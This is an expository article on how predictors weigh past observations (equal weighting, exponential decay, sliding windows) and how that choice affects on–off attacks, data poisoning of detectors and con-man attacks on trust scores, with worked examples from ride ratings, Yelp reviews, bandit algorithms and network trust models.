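# Bounded memory and recency-weighted learning as defences against manipulation by strategic agents

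## How a predictor weighs its past, and two ways to manipulate it

A *predictor* is a person, firm, algorithm or rule that forms an estimate from past observations and acts on it. For example, a lender studies a borrower's repayments, a marketplace averages a seller's reviews, and intrusion-detection software learns what normal network traffic looks like from the traffic it has already received. A *manipulator* is an agent that chooses its conduct partly for its effect on later estimates, as a seller might when it knows that reviews bring customers.

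One proposed defence against manipulation is for the predictor to base its estimate on recent observations and give old ones little or no weight, so that an agent cannot rely for years on a good reputation. Game theorists, economists, security engineers and regulators have all studied versions of this idea, and they disagree about whether it makes a predictor harder or easier to exploit. Much of the disagreement comes from simple arithmetic about how much weight each observation gets.

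For example, according to Uber's *How star ratings work*, riders score each trip from one to five stars, and a driver's rating is the average of the last 500 scores. A rider who checks the rating before getting in is the predictor. A driver who takes great care while the rating is low and stops bothering once it is high would be a manipulator. Uber also tells new drivers to expect their rating to swing over the first 50 to 100 trips, because few scores make up the average. One angry rider's score makes up a tenth of the average when there are ten scores, but only a five-hundredth when there are 500.

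### Three ways to weigh the past

Write m for the current estimate and x for the newest observation. A predictor can then learn by one short update:

m ← m + α(x − m)

The predictor compares each new observation with its prediction, then moves the prediction a fraction α of the way towards the observation. This fraction is called the *gain*, and how it changes over time determines what kind of memory the predictor has.

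- **Equal weighting.** The predictor sets α = 1/n at the nth observation. The result is the ordinary average of everything so far, in which every observation has weight 1/n. The gain shrinks for ever, so an old predictor hardly moves.
- **Exponential decay.** The predictor keeps α fixed. Each new observation gets weight α and all the older weights shrink by the factor 1 − α, so that an observation j steps old has weight α(1 − α)^j, as Weisstein, in *Exponential Smoothing*, sets out.
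- **Sliding window.** Only the last M observations count, each with weight 1/M. The update is m ← m + (x − x_old)/M, where x_old is the observation that drops out.

Equal weighting and exponential decay are closely related. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a study of attacks on software that flags unusual data, uses one formula for both. If the count n keeps growing, the software weights all past data equally, and if the designer freezes n, it forgets old data at a constant rate. Movellan's *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing* shows that the exponential average, rescaled so that its weights sum to one, approaches the plain average as α goes to zero.

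The window requires the predictor to store all M observations, whereas exponential decay requires only m. Each observation also keeps its full weight until it drops out of the window. A driver's rating can therefore jump when a bad trip from 500 trips ago drops out, and a manipulator can predict when this will happen by counting trips.

To compare a window with an exponential average, it helps to match them on noise. Suppose the true quantity never changes and the observations scatter around it independently with variance σ². The average of a window then has variance σ²/M. For exponential decay the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is a geometric series:

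α² × [1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α/(2 − α)

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives this as the value the variance settles to once the starting value no longer matters. Setting 1/M equal to α/(2 − α) gives M = 2/α − 1, so a steady exponential average with a gain of 0.05 is as noisy as a window of 39 observations. The SAS software manual's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the same rule solved for the gain, which is 2/(w + 1) for a window of w observations. The *memory length*, meaning how far back observations still matter, is therefore taken as roughly 2/α for exponential decay and M for a window.

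Equal noise does not mean equal weights, though. With α = 0.05 about 86% of the total weight lies on the latest 39 observations and the rest trails off behind them. The newest observation has nearly twice the weight that it would have in the matching window. After 1,000 observations the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Weight of the newest observation | Weight of the observation 100 steps old |
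| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weighting | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sliding window, M = 500 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Sliding window, M = 39 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

The weights in each rule sum to one, so a predictor that puts less weight on the distant past must put more on the recent past.

Even when everyone is honest, a predictor has good reason to discount old observations if the quantity it estimates *drifts*, meaning that it really changes over time. Drivers, for example, get better, get tired or buy a worse car. The best gain depends on how fast the quantity drifts compared with how noisy the observations are. The presence of a manipulator can make the best gain higher or lower.

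### Spending credit and planting evidence

In an *on–off attack* the manipulator behaves well until the predictor trusts it, behaves badly while the trust lasts, and then starts again. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) describes the attack for computer nodes that share stored data, where a node earns trust in its ON phase and exploits it in its OFF phase. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) instead uses ON for the attacking phase. In *TrustGuard*, a design for reputation systems in networks without a central authority, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) describe nodes that alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. In their experiments, a simple average gave no protection.

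*Poisoning* means planting observations that move the estimate where the manipulator wants it. In the version Kloft and Laskov study, the attacker cannot alter the data a detector has already learned from but can send it more. The attacker keeps sending points that are as unusual as they can be while still passing as normal. Each one slightly shifts the range that the detector classifies as normal, until the real attack falls inside it. A driver could do the equivalent by having friends book short trips and leave five stars.

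The two overlap, since the good phase of an on–off attack is also conduct chosen for its effect on an estimate. They differ in that an on–off attacker benefits while a high estimate is slow to fall, whereas a poisoner benefits when the estimate moves quickly.

Suppose riders refuse any driver rated below 4.5. One driver has 1,000 five-star trips and from now on gives one-star service every time. Another has 1,000 three-star trips and recruits friends to leave five-star ratings. How many more trips can the first driver make before riders refuse, and how many ratings from friends does the second need to reach 4.5?

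| Rule | One-star trips before the good driver's rating falls below 4.5 | Planted five-star ratings that lift the mediocre driver to 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weighting | 143 | 3,000 |
| Sliding window, M = 500 | 63 | 375 |
| Sliding window, M = 39 | 5 | 30 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.05 | 3 | 28 |

Under equal weighting, both numbers also grow with the length of the record, reaching 1,429 and 30,000 after 10,000 trips. Under the other rules, they stay constant once the record is longer than the memory.

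A natural conjecture is that forgetting helps against on–off attacks, because it reduces the credit an agent can build up and later exploit, but hurts against poisoning, because it makes each planted observation count for more. The claim about poisoning seems fairly safe for a plain average, at least while nothing limits how much data the manipulator can plant. The claim about on–off attacks is less certain, for two reasons that the same example illustrates.

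One is that a short memory also erases bad conduct. The right-hand column of the table can be read as the number of honest five-star trips a driver needs to recover after a spree of bad conduct has lowered the rating to 3.0. That number is in the thousands under equal weighting and 28 under exponential decay. Srivatsa and colleagues warn that when a system stores a short history, wrongdoing disappears after about as many intervals as the system stores. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) shows the effect in a simulated network of connected devices, where an exponentially weighted score let a source of malicious data recover quickly once it behaved well. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* criticises two rival schemes that emphasise recent scores because a few good transactions are enough to repair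 the damage.

The other reason is that forgetting does not change how often a patient manipulator can cheat in the long run. If a manipulator never lets its rating fall below 4.5, its scores must average at least 4.5 over time, so it can give one-star service on at most one trip in eight under every rule in the table. Forgetting limits only how many of those bad trips can come in a single burst. Whether the burst or the rate matters more depends on the setting; for example, a seller planning to vanish with the customers' money cares only about the burst.

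### Three things that "exploited" can mean

Studies of manipulation report results that sound comparable and often are not, because they measure different things.

The *manipulator's gain* is what the agent earns beyond what it would have earned by ignoring its effect on the estimate. The *predictor's loss* is how much worse off the predictor ends up. Learning theorists usually measure this loss as regret, which is how much worse the learner did than the best fixed action in hindsight. The *error of the estimate* is the distance between the estimate and the true value.

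The driver's gain, the error in the estimate and the rider's loss can differ widely. A driver who skips a safety check gains two minutes, but the rider may lose much more. If friends push a driver's rating from 4.7 to 4.9 and riders only care whether it is at least 4.5, the estimate is wrong but nobody has lost anything. Riders can also lose a lot when the estimate is accurate, for example if the rating correctly reflects that one trip in ten is bad, but the driver saves the bad trips for passengers with a plane to catch.

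Kloft and Laskov measure how far the attacker has moved the centre of the "normal" region towards the attack point, as a multiple of that region's radius. An upper limit on this distance bounds the error of the estimate. They call it a bound on the attacker's gain, but the two are equivalent only if the attacker gets what it wants once the centre has moved far enough, which is a reasonable assumption for a break-in and less so elsewhere.

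Srivatsa and colleagues use an odder measure. They define a node's cost as the long-run average of its behaviour minus its trust value, both on a scale from zero to one. When behaviour exceeds trust, the node is building a reputation, and when trust exceeds behaviour, it is misusing one. The designer wants the cost for bad nodes to be as high as possible. But a plain sliding window or exponential average of behaviour always gives a long-run cost of zero, whatever its memory length, because each piece of behaviour eventually enters the average with a total weight of one and the two kinds of gap cancel. The cost is zero even though the node may have gained a great deal from well-timed misbehaviour. To make the cost positive, the designer has to treat rises and falls differently. *TrustGuard* does this by giving a sudden fall in reputation more weight than a rise.

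### Predictors that follow a rule and predictors that ask why

The drivers in the example could work out their best plan because they knew the formula. Security researchers normally assume that attackers have this knowledge. Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret, and assume the attacker knows both the algorithm and its current state. Salehi-Abari and White, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, study "con-man" agents, who cooperate until a known trust formula rates them highly, cheat once, and cooperate again. They report that several published trust models are vulnerable to this strategy.

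All of those victims are *fixed-rule* predictors, which apply the same formula to every observation, regardless of who produced it or why. The formula may include defences against manipulation, as *TrustGuard*'s does, but the designer chose them in advance, so a manipulator can plan around them.

A *reasoning* predictor asks what the agent stood to gain by behaving as it did. Suppose a rider believes that a driver is either steadily careful or an opportunist who will be careful only until the rating is high. During the build-up both kinds drive in the same way. By Bayes' rule, a careful trip multiplies the odds that the driver is steady by

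P(careful trip | steady) / P(careful trip | opportunist)

which is 1 in this phase, so the odds do not move. An average would have climbed with every trip. The reasoner gives no credit for conduct that an opportunist would have copied.

For this protection to work, the rider needs a fairly good idea of what opportunists want and how patient they are. Even steady drivers have bad days, which can be mistaken for opportunism. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) addresses the same problem in sensor networks, where a scheme that lets nodes regain trust has to distinguish temporary faults from disguised attacks.

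Forgetting also affects the two kinds of predictor differently. For a fixed rule, a shorter memory changes some weights, and the consequences can be calculated as in the tables above. A reasoner with a shorter memory has less evidence, and the opportunist knows this and may change its plan. The reasoner then has to allow for the new plan, so the effect of a shorter memory depends on how both adjust.

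## Accuracy and adaptation when nobody manipulates

Even when nobody is trying to fool the predictor, the best memory length balances the error from outdated observations against the error from noise in a short record. If the quantity being predicted drifts in a simple enough way, a little algebra gives the best length.

### A quantity that drifts steadily

Suppose the true quantity μ follows a random walk, taking a small random step with mean zero and variance q before each observation. Each observation equals the current μ plus independent noise with variance σ². The predictor's error is the average squared distance between its estimate and the current μ.

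In a sliding window of M observations, noise contributes σ²/M to the error. The rest comes from staleness. The latest step of the walk is missing from M − 1 of the M observations, the step before it is missing from M − 2, and so on. Staleness therefore contributes

q × [(M − 1)² + (M − 2)² + … + 1²]/M² = q(M − 1)(2M − 1)/(6M) ≈ qM/3

and the total is about σ²/M + qM/3. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at M = √(3σ²/q).

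For exponential decay, let P be the error just after an observation. The walk then takes another step, which raises the error to P + q. Moving the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the next observation leaves an error of

(1 − α)²(P + q) + α²σ²

This is smallest when α = (P + q)/(P + q + σ²), and its value there is ασ². After many observations the error stops changing from one round to the next, so P is also equal to ασ². Substituting this into the formula for α gives

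α²/(1 − α) = q/σ²

The economist John Muth showed in 1960 that exponential weights are the best possible for this kind of drift. The Kalman filter, which sets its gain at each step according to how uncertain the current estimate is, produces the same weights once the gain stops changing.

Take σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, so that a typical step is a tenth the size of the typical noise. The best window is then about 17 observations. The approximate formula puts its error at 0.115, and the exact sum gives 0.111. The best gain is about 0.095, with an error of 0.095. Equal weighting over 1,000 observations has an error of about 3.3, which is worse than ignoring the entire record except for the latest observation:

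| Rule | Error with drift (q = 0.01) | Error with no drift | Observations needed to absorb half of a sudden jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weighting, 1,000 observations | 3.3 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Sliding window, M = 17 | 0.11 | 0.059 | 9 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 7 |
| Latest observation only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With this much drift, the equal-weighted average becomes worse than the latest observation alone after about 300 observations, and it keeps getting worse as more data arrive.

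Doubling or halving the best gain in this example raises the error from 0.095 to a little over 0.12, so a rough idea of the drift rate is enough to get most of the benefit. Being wrong by a factor of ten raises the error much more.

### Sudden jumps, and no change at all

Real changes are often abrupt, as when a restaurant loses its chef. Suppose μ stays constant for 1,000 observations and then jumps once. With a gain of 0.095, the estimate covers half of the distance to the new value in about 7 observations and 90% of it in about 23. An equal-weighted average needs 1,000 new observations to cover half, as many as it had before the jump, and 9,000 to cover 90%.

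The window of 17 takes slightly longer than exponential decay to adjust halfway to a change, but it adjusts fully after 17 observations, whereas the exponential average keeps a small trace of the old value. Such differences are usually minor. *Recency, Consistent Learning, and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2014) compares decaying weights with limited memory as models of how players learn in games, and shows that the two produce similar beliefs.

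If the quantity being predicted never changes, forgetting old observations only adds error. With a gain of 0.095, the squared error never falls below 0.05, which a plain average reaches after 20 observations. After 1,000 observations, the squared error is 50 times that of a plain average, as if the predictor had discarded 980 of them. With q = 0, the Kalman filter uses a gain of 1/n at the nth observation, which weights all observations equally.

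### How far Yelp's averages were from current quality

Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, estimated how fast restaurant quality drifts, using 134,730 reviews of 4,101 Seattle restaurants on the review site Yelp. Yelp displayed the simple average of each restaurant's ratings. In their example, one restaurant gets two stars for a year and then four stars for a year, while another gets the same ratings in the opposite order. Both average three stars, but most diners would rather eat at the one that improved.

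In their model, a restaurant's quality takes a random step every quarter, and each reviewer observes the current quality with some noise. Reviewers can also differ in how harsh they are and in how much earlier reviews sway them. Drift and noise can be distinguished because some reviews arrive days apart and others months apart. Drift makes consecutive reviews differ more on average when the gap between them is longer, while the effect of noise doesn't depend on the gap.

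They estimate a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 stars for the quarterly step and 0.92 to 0.98 stars for a single reviewer's noise. They describe the drift as 0.49 to 0.54 stars a year, which is four times the quarterly figure. This annual figure looks too high because independent steps partly cancel. The standard deviation of four steps is only twice that of one, or roughly 0.24 to 0.27 stars.

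Even this slower drift is enough to make old reviews misleading, but how quickly they become useless depends on how often new ones arrive. Putting a quarterly step of 0.13 and a noise of 0.95 into the formula for the best gain gives the following memory lengths:

| Reviews arrive | Best gain | Memory length in reviews | Memory length in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once a quarter | 0.13 | 16 | 4 years |
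| Once a month | 0.076 | 26 | 2 years |
| Once a day | 0.014 | 140 | 4 to 5 months |

The memory behind a busy restaurant's rating should therefore cover more reviews but fewer months. This helps explain why the moving averages that Dai and colleagues tried, over the last 6, 12 and 18 months, were even further from their adjusted rating than the simple average was. That result need not count against forgetting, because the median restaurant had only 14 reviews in total and a short calendar window discarded most of the information about it.

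The estimated error in the simple average depends on why each restaurant's ratings tend to fall over time. If the only reason is that later reviewers are harsher, the simple average was more than 0.15 stars from the adjusted rating for 41% of restaurants at the end of the sample, and more than 0.25 stars away for 19%. If restaurants actually get worse, the figures are 19% and 5%. The lower figures are probably a better guide to the effect of forgetting alone, since the higher ones also include a correction for harshness. In both cases, the gap grew as restaurants accumulated reviews.

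One weakness is that nobody observed the restaurants' true quality, so the study measures how far Yelp's average was from the best estimate under a particular model. A different model of drift would have given a different gap. Dai and colleagues checked the premise in an online survey of 239 people, and 87% wanted recent reviews to have more weight, but this shows only that users find the idea sensible.

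The study also simulates the effect of one unreasonably low rating. When that rating is the fifth review, the adjusted rating falls further than the simple average, because the adjusted rating gives more weight to new reviews, but it then recovers sooner.

### People who overweight the latest outcome

Many people behave as if they had a very short memory, even in situations that don't change over time. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich studied this in *Recency, Records and Recaps*, using a trading game that participants played online for money.

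A computerised seller owns an object worth v points to it, where v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The object is worth v + 3 to the buyer, who has to name a price b without knowing v. The seller accepts if b is at least v. A bid therefore succeeds with probability b/10, and the objects it wins are worth only b/2 to the seller on average, because the seller keeps the valuable ones. The buyer's expected profit is

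(b/10) × (3 − b/2)

which is highest at b = 3, where it equals 0.45 points. A bid of 5 earns 0.25 on average and a bid of 6 earns nothing.

In the first experiment, 190 people played 30 rounds each, either in this version or in one where the object was worth v + 6 to the buyer and the best bid was 6. Over the last ten rounds, the average bid was 5.15 in the first version, which was far too high, and 6.02 in the second, which was almost exactly right.

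Strong recency can explain both results. A buyer who expected the next value to equal the last one would bid that value, so their bids would average about 5 whatever the object was worth to them. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich also simulated learners who gave a high but less extreme weight to recent rounds. These learners overbid in the first version and did nearly as well as possible in the second. If recency does explain both results, the good bids in the second version aren't evidence that people had learned the game better.

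A competing explanation is that people misjudged the objects they failed to buy, since buyers whose bids were rejected never learned the object's value. A second experiment with 75 people removed this problem by revealing the value after every round, and the bids didn't improve. It also tested recency more directly. An unusually high or low value strongly affected the next bid but had no detectable effect on the two bids after that.

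The third experiment tested whether the trouble was a lack of memory. It had 273 participants, all in the version where the best bid is 3. A control group played against one seller per round. In the other two groups each bid applied to ten sellers at once. One of these groups saw the details of all ten transactions, while the other saw only a recap, which consisted of the average profit and the average value of the objects bought. The average bids over the last ten rounds were:

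| Feedback after each round | Average bid (best bid = 3) |
| --- | --- |
| One transaction | 5.02 |
| Ten transactions in detail | 5.22 |
| Averages over ten transactions | 4.02 |

The people who saw every detail had all the information in the recap and more, but did no better than the control group. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich conclude that people forgot past outcomes and also struggled to turn a list of them into a useful summary.

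Averages would help because the profit from a single round is noisy. At a bid of 5, it has a standard deviation of about one point, whereas bidding 3 instead gains only 0.2 points per round on average. Most purchases at a price of 5 even make a profit. Someone who reacts to the latest outcome is therefore reacting almost entirely to luck. Averaging ten transactions cuts the noise to about a third, so reacting to the latest screen does less damage. Some noise remains, which is consistent with the recap group still bidding a point too much.

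The task was short and the sums were small, so people may do better when more is at stake or when they can keep their own records. Still, the experiment suggests that a predictor can respond to recent data without sacrificing accuracy if someone first combines the data into larger batches. More recent theory also treats memory as something others can influence. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, model people who recall only a random part of their experience, and use this to explain the effect of reminders and why people underreact to large samples.

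### Choosing a memory length without knowing the drift

The formulas above require the predictor to know q. Dai and colleagues could estimate it from years of reviews, but a predictor often has to act before it has that much data.

Researchers usually study this as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. This makes drift harder to handle, because the learner gets no evidence when an option it has stopped choosing improves. A standard method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), deals with uncertainty by adding a bonus to each option's average reward and choosing the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options tried less often.

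Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two versions of UCB that reduce or remove the influence of old observations. One applies exponential decay to both the average and the bonus, and the other uses a sliding window. They measure regret against always picking the option that is best at that moment, which is a stricter standard than the best fixed action.

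Suppose there are T rounds and the rewards change abruptly C times. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their limit on the number of wrong choices under exponential decay is

αT + C/α

The first term is the loss from forgetting, since the learner has to keep retesting options it had already found to be bad. The second is the delay after each change, while old rewards still dominate the averages. As with the window and the random walk, the first term rises with the gain and the second falls. They balance at α = √(C/T). With four changes in 10,000 rounds, this gives a gain of 0.02, or a memory of about 100 rounds.

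Garivier and Moulines also prove that if a method's regret grows only with the logarithm of T when nothing changes, its regret must be at least of order T/log T when changes can occur. This is nearly as bad as not learning. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), the sliding window did slightly better than exponential decay in the simulations of changing rewards, and both did far better than ordinary UCB.

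Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi assume a *variation budget* V, which limits the total distance that rewards can move over all T rounds. This suits rewards that move a little in every round better than a count of abrupt changes does. A learner that periodically discards what it has learned and starts again can keep its regret to roughly V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The best time between restarts grows in proportion to (T/V)^(2/3), so the learner still needs a rough estimate of V.

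Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that even a learner with a well-chosen window does worse than some other learners in the worst case. They begin with learners that keep their full history. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. The learner picks the option with the best average, apart from occasional random trials. It keeps preferring A until it has tried B as many times since the change as before it, the same delay that equal weighting caused after a jump. They prove that the regret can reach at least T/8 however often the learner makes random trials.

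The paper then analyses UCB with a sliding window and at most one change. If the window is long, it may still be full of old rewards when the change comes. A short window causes problems when nothing changes but two options are almost equally good, because the learner keeps forgetting which is better and has to find out again. For every window length, regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) in at least one of these cases. EXP3.S, which always keeps some weight on every option so that a bad one can recover, achieves regret of roughly T^(1/2).

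This result concerns growth rates and is less informative about games of ordinary length. The lower limit that Mendelson and Tadmor prove for the sliding window includes a factor of 1/20, while the guarantee for EXP3.S that Garivier and Moulines quote has a factor of about 2.6. With two options, the lower limit exceeds the guarantee only after more than a trillion rounds. The actual performance of the two methods may diverge much sooner, but the proofs don't establish that. They do show that tuning the window can't fix the problem in general.

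Long windows also take up storage. In *Online Learning with Recency*, Braverman, Wang and colleagues consider a learner that sees a stream of options, of which only the latest W remain available. They show that finding the best available option is hard unless the learner stores a number of options roughly proportional to W, though it can find a nearly best one with less storage.

Another approach is to let the data determine the memory length. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà's ADWIN method, short for "adaptive windowing", lets the window grow while the data look stable. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The predictor therefore keeps nearly all its data in a stable world and quickly discards old data after a large change.

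Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. Suppose the method requires a difference of four standard errors and the older part of the window is long enough that its noise is negligible. The method then needs about 16 new observations to detect a jump as large as the noise in a single observation, but about 256 to detect a jump a quarter of that size. The designer can lower the threshold to catch small changes sooner, but this causes more false alarms, each of which makes the method discard good data.

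## Trust scores and agents who alternate good and bad conduct

Computers often have to deal with other computers they know nothing about. In a peer-to-peer network, they exchange files directly, with no central operator to vet them. In a sensor network, cheap devices relay each other's measurements, and some may be faulty or under an attacker's control. Each computer, or *node*, can protect itself by giving every other node a *trust score* based on its past conduct and dealing only with those that score highly. The formula is usually fixed and often public, which makes it fairly easy to work out how forgetting past conduct affects an on–off attack, in which a node alternates between good and bad conduct.

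### The beta score and its forgetting factor

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed one of the best-known scores, the *beta reputation score*, in 2002. The predictor counts an agent's good acts, r, and its bad acts, s, and computes

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

This score is the probability that the agent's next act will be good, if the predictor began by treating every possible rate of good conduct as equally likely. A stranger scores 0.5, and an agent with eight good acts and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. The formula adds one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to the record, then weights all acts equally.

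Jøsang and Ismail also included a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. The predictor multiplies both counts by λ before adding each new act, which amounts to exponential decay with a gain of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.95, the two counts never total more than 20, so even a flawless agent's score levels off at 21/22, or about 0.95.

Designers originally made trust scores forget old evidence because agents' conduct can drift. Ehab ElSalamouny, Karl Krukow and Vladimiro Sassone later analysed how well exponential decay works when conduct changes. In their model, an agent switches at random between several hidden states, each with its own probability of a good act. They derived an exact formula for the expected error of a decaying beta score, which a designer can use to choose the decay rate.

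A simpler calculation, based on squared error, shows roughly how long the memory should be. Suppose an agent behaves well 90% of the time in one state and 10% of the time in the other. If it switches states every 100 acts on average, the best gain for a plain exponential average is about 0.22, which corresponds to a memory of about nine acts. If it switches every 1,000 acts, the best gain is about 0.08, a memory of about 25 acts.

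Designers also adopted forgetting as a defence against on–off attacks, reasoning that a long good record hides recent bad conduct. But an on–off attacker switches to bad conduct when its score is high, which is when the score is most misleading. A decay rate that minimises the average error against random switching may therefore do little to limit what an attacker can take.

### Stored credit and the long-run rate

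In this illustration, which does not describe any published system, nodes deal with an agent as long as its score is at least 0.8, and the agent has already performed 1,000 good acts. For simplicity, the example omits the two imaginary acts, so the score is a plain average or a plain exponential average.

Under equal weighting, the score falls to exactly 0.8 (1,000/1,250) after 250 bad acts, and below 0.8 after one more. Under exponential decay with α = 0.05, each bad act multiplies the score by 0.95, so it is 0.81 after four bad acts and 0.77 after five.

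| | Equal weighting | Exponential decay, α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad acts before service stops, after 1,000 good acts | 251 | 5 |
| Bad acts before service stops, after 10,000 good acts | 2,501 | 5 |
| Good acts needed per bad act when hovering at 0.8 | 4 | about 4 |

Forgetting therefore removes nearly all of the stored credit. The last row concerns a patient agent that hovers around the threshold indefinitely, as in the driver example. At a score of T, a bad act lowers the score by the gain times T, and a good act raises it by the gain times 1 − T. To stay level, the agent needs

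T/(1 − T)

good acts for every bad one. The gain cancels, so the memory length makes no difference. At T = 0.8 the agent needs four good acts per bad one and can misbehave in one act out of five.

This calculation treats the steps as small. With α = 0.05, a single bad act at 0.8 lowers the score to 0.76. If other nodes refuse to deal with the agent as soon as its score falls below 0.8, the score has to reach 0.842 before each bad act, which reduces the agent's rate of bad acts to a little more than one in six. A shorter memory makes the steps larger and the required margin wider, so it slightly reduces the long-run rate of bad acts when nodes enforce the threshold strictly.

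An agent that hovers can commit roughly 2,000 bad acts over its next 10,000 acts under either rule. The extra 250 bad acts that equal weighting allows matter mainly to an agent that plans to leave.

### The con-man attack on published trust models

The con-man agents introduced earlier follow nearly the same strategy. Salehi-Abari and White prove that under four kinds of trust model, such an agent can cheat once each time its score reaches the threshold and repeat this indefinitely, because the amount of good conduct needed to restore its score never increases.

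One of the models is called Regret, which has nothing to do with regret in learning theory. It weights each act in proportion to its position in the record, so the newest act counts for almost twice as much as it would under equal weighting. Another, FIRE, uses exponential decay. A third, by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh, has separate gains for good and bad acts. With the threshold at 0.8 on a scale from zero to one, the formulas give these prices:

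| Trust model | Weights | Good acts needed after each bad one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta score | Equal | 4 |
| Regret | Rising with position in the record | Fewer than 4 |
| FIRE | Exponential decay, here with α = 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Yu and Singh | Gains of 0.05 for good acts and 0.25 for bad ones | 5.6 |

The figure for FIRE is below four because the agent cheats when its score is at the threshold and lets the score fall below it. This assumes that other nodes keep dealing with the agent while its score recovers. The proofs also assume, for simplicity, that the score is exactly at the threshold before each bad act.

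Salehi-Abari and White consider the beta score and Regret more vulnerable than FIRE because an attacker can exploit them without knowing any of their settings, whereas under FIRE the exact number of good acts needed to make up for a bad one depends on the decay rate. That dependence gives little protection in practice. At a threshold of 0.8, four good acts are enough to make up for one bad act at every decay rate, so an attacker that doesn't know the rate can perform four each time.

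### Making bad acts count for more

Forgetting leaves the long-run rate almost unchanged because good and bad acts have the same gain. A designer who wants a lower rate can make the gains unequal. Suppose a bad act has a gain of 0.25 and a good act a gain of 0.05. An agent that misbehaves at 0.8 drops to 0.6. Each good act then closes 5% of the remaining distance to 1, so the agent needs 14 good acts to return to 0.8. It can now misbehave in only one act out of fifteen. (The price is higher than under Yu and Singh's rule with the same gains because their formula deducts less from a high score.)

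This also harms honest agents. A single mistake lowers an agent's score from 1 to 0.75, which is below the threshold. Five good acts would restore the agent's standing, but if nobody deals with an agent below the threshold, it cannot perform them and its score stays at 0.75 permanently.

Even if other nodes keep dealing with it, the score no longer measures how often the agent behaves well. Suppose an honest agent makes a mistake in one act out of twenty. Its score settles where the expected rise from good acts equals the expected fall from bad ones:

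0.95 × 0.05 × (1 − m) = 0.05 × 0.25 × m

This gives an average score m of 0.79, so an agent that behaves well 95% of the time is below the threshold about as often as above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would let an honest agent stay above it after an occasional error, but would also reduce the number of good acts a hovering agent needs to make up for each bad one from 14 to six or seven.

*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* uses a much stronger asymmetry. Its score runs from −1 to 1, with a threshold of zero. When an agent in good standing has a bad time slot, that slot gets a gain of 0.999, which erases almost all of the agent's good record. Good slots after that get a gain of 0.001.

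In the simulation, the attacker behaved well for 100 slots and attacked for 50, repeated this cycle once, and then behaved well for the last 200. Equal weighting responded too slowly to show the first attack as it happened. With exponential decay, the score fell quickly but also recovered quickly when good behaviour resumed. The asymmetric score fell at once and was still low after the final 200 good slots.

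A false alarm from the monitoring software would lower an honest device's score as much as a real attack would. From a score of −0.5, the device would then need about 405 slots of perfect conduct to return to zero. The researchers suggest milder settings for noisy networks. The scheme also gives further bad slots a gain of only 0.001 once the score is below zero, so an attacker at that point loses almost nothing more by continuing.

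After every bad act, Salehi-Abari and White's own remedy, AER, permanently raises the gain for bad acts in Yu and Singh's rule and lowers the gain for good acts. They prove that the number of good acts needed to recover rises with each offence and has no upper limit. If the gains start at 0.05 for good acts and 0.25 for bad acts, and the bad-act gain moves a tenth of the way towards 1 each time, recovering from the first five offences takes roughly 10, 19, 39, 84 and 196 good acts.

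AER therefore keeps a permanent count of each agent's offences. This defeats the con-man, but it also eventually prevents honest agents from recovering the trust they lose through accidental errors. An agent that makes an accidental error once in 100 acts would need more good acts to recover from its fifth error than it can expect to perform before its sixth.

### How much history TrustGuard needs

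The *TrustGuard* experiments provide some direct evidence on memory length. Srivatsa and colleagues compute each node's score from its conduct in the current interval, R, and its average conduct over a stored history, H:

score = αR + βH + γ(R − H)

In the experiments on memory length, γ was 0.05 when an agent's conduct was better than its history and 0.2 when it was worse, so the last term deducts more during a decline than it adds during a recovery.

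The simulation had about 1,024 nodes, including malicious ones that switched between good and bad conduct every 10 intervals. The average amount by which the attackers' behaviour exceeded their trust score was in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02 for histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals. With a longer memory, attackers therefore had to do more good conduct than their scores reflected. One likely reason for the jump at 15 is that a history longer than the good phase always includes a substantial part of the last bad phase.

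The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the weights changed along with the length of the history. α was 0.2 and β was 0.8 for the shortest history, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 for the longest, so some of the difference may come from the lower weight on current conduct. Second, the cost measure doesn't show how much the attackers gained.

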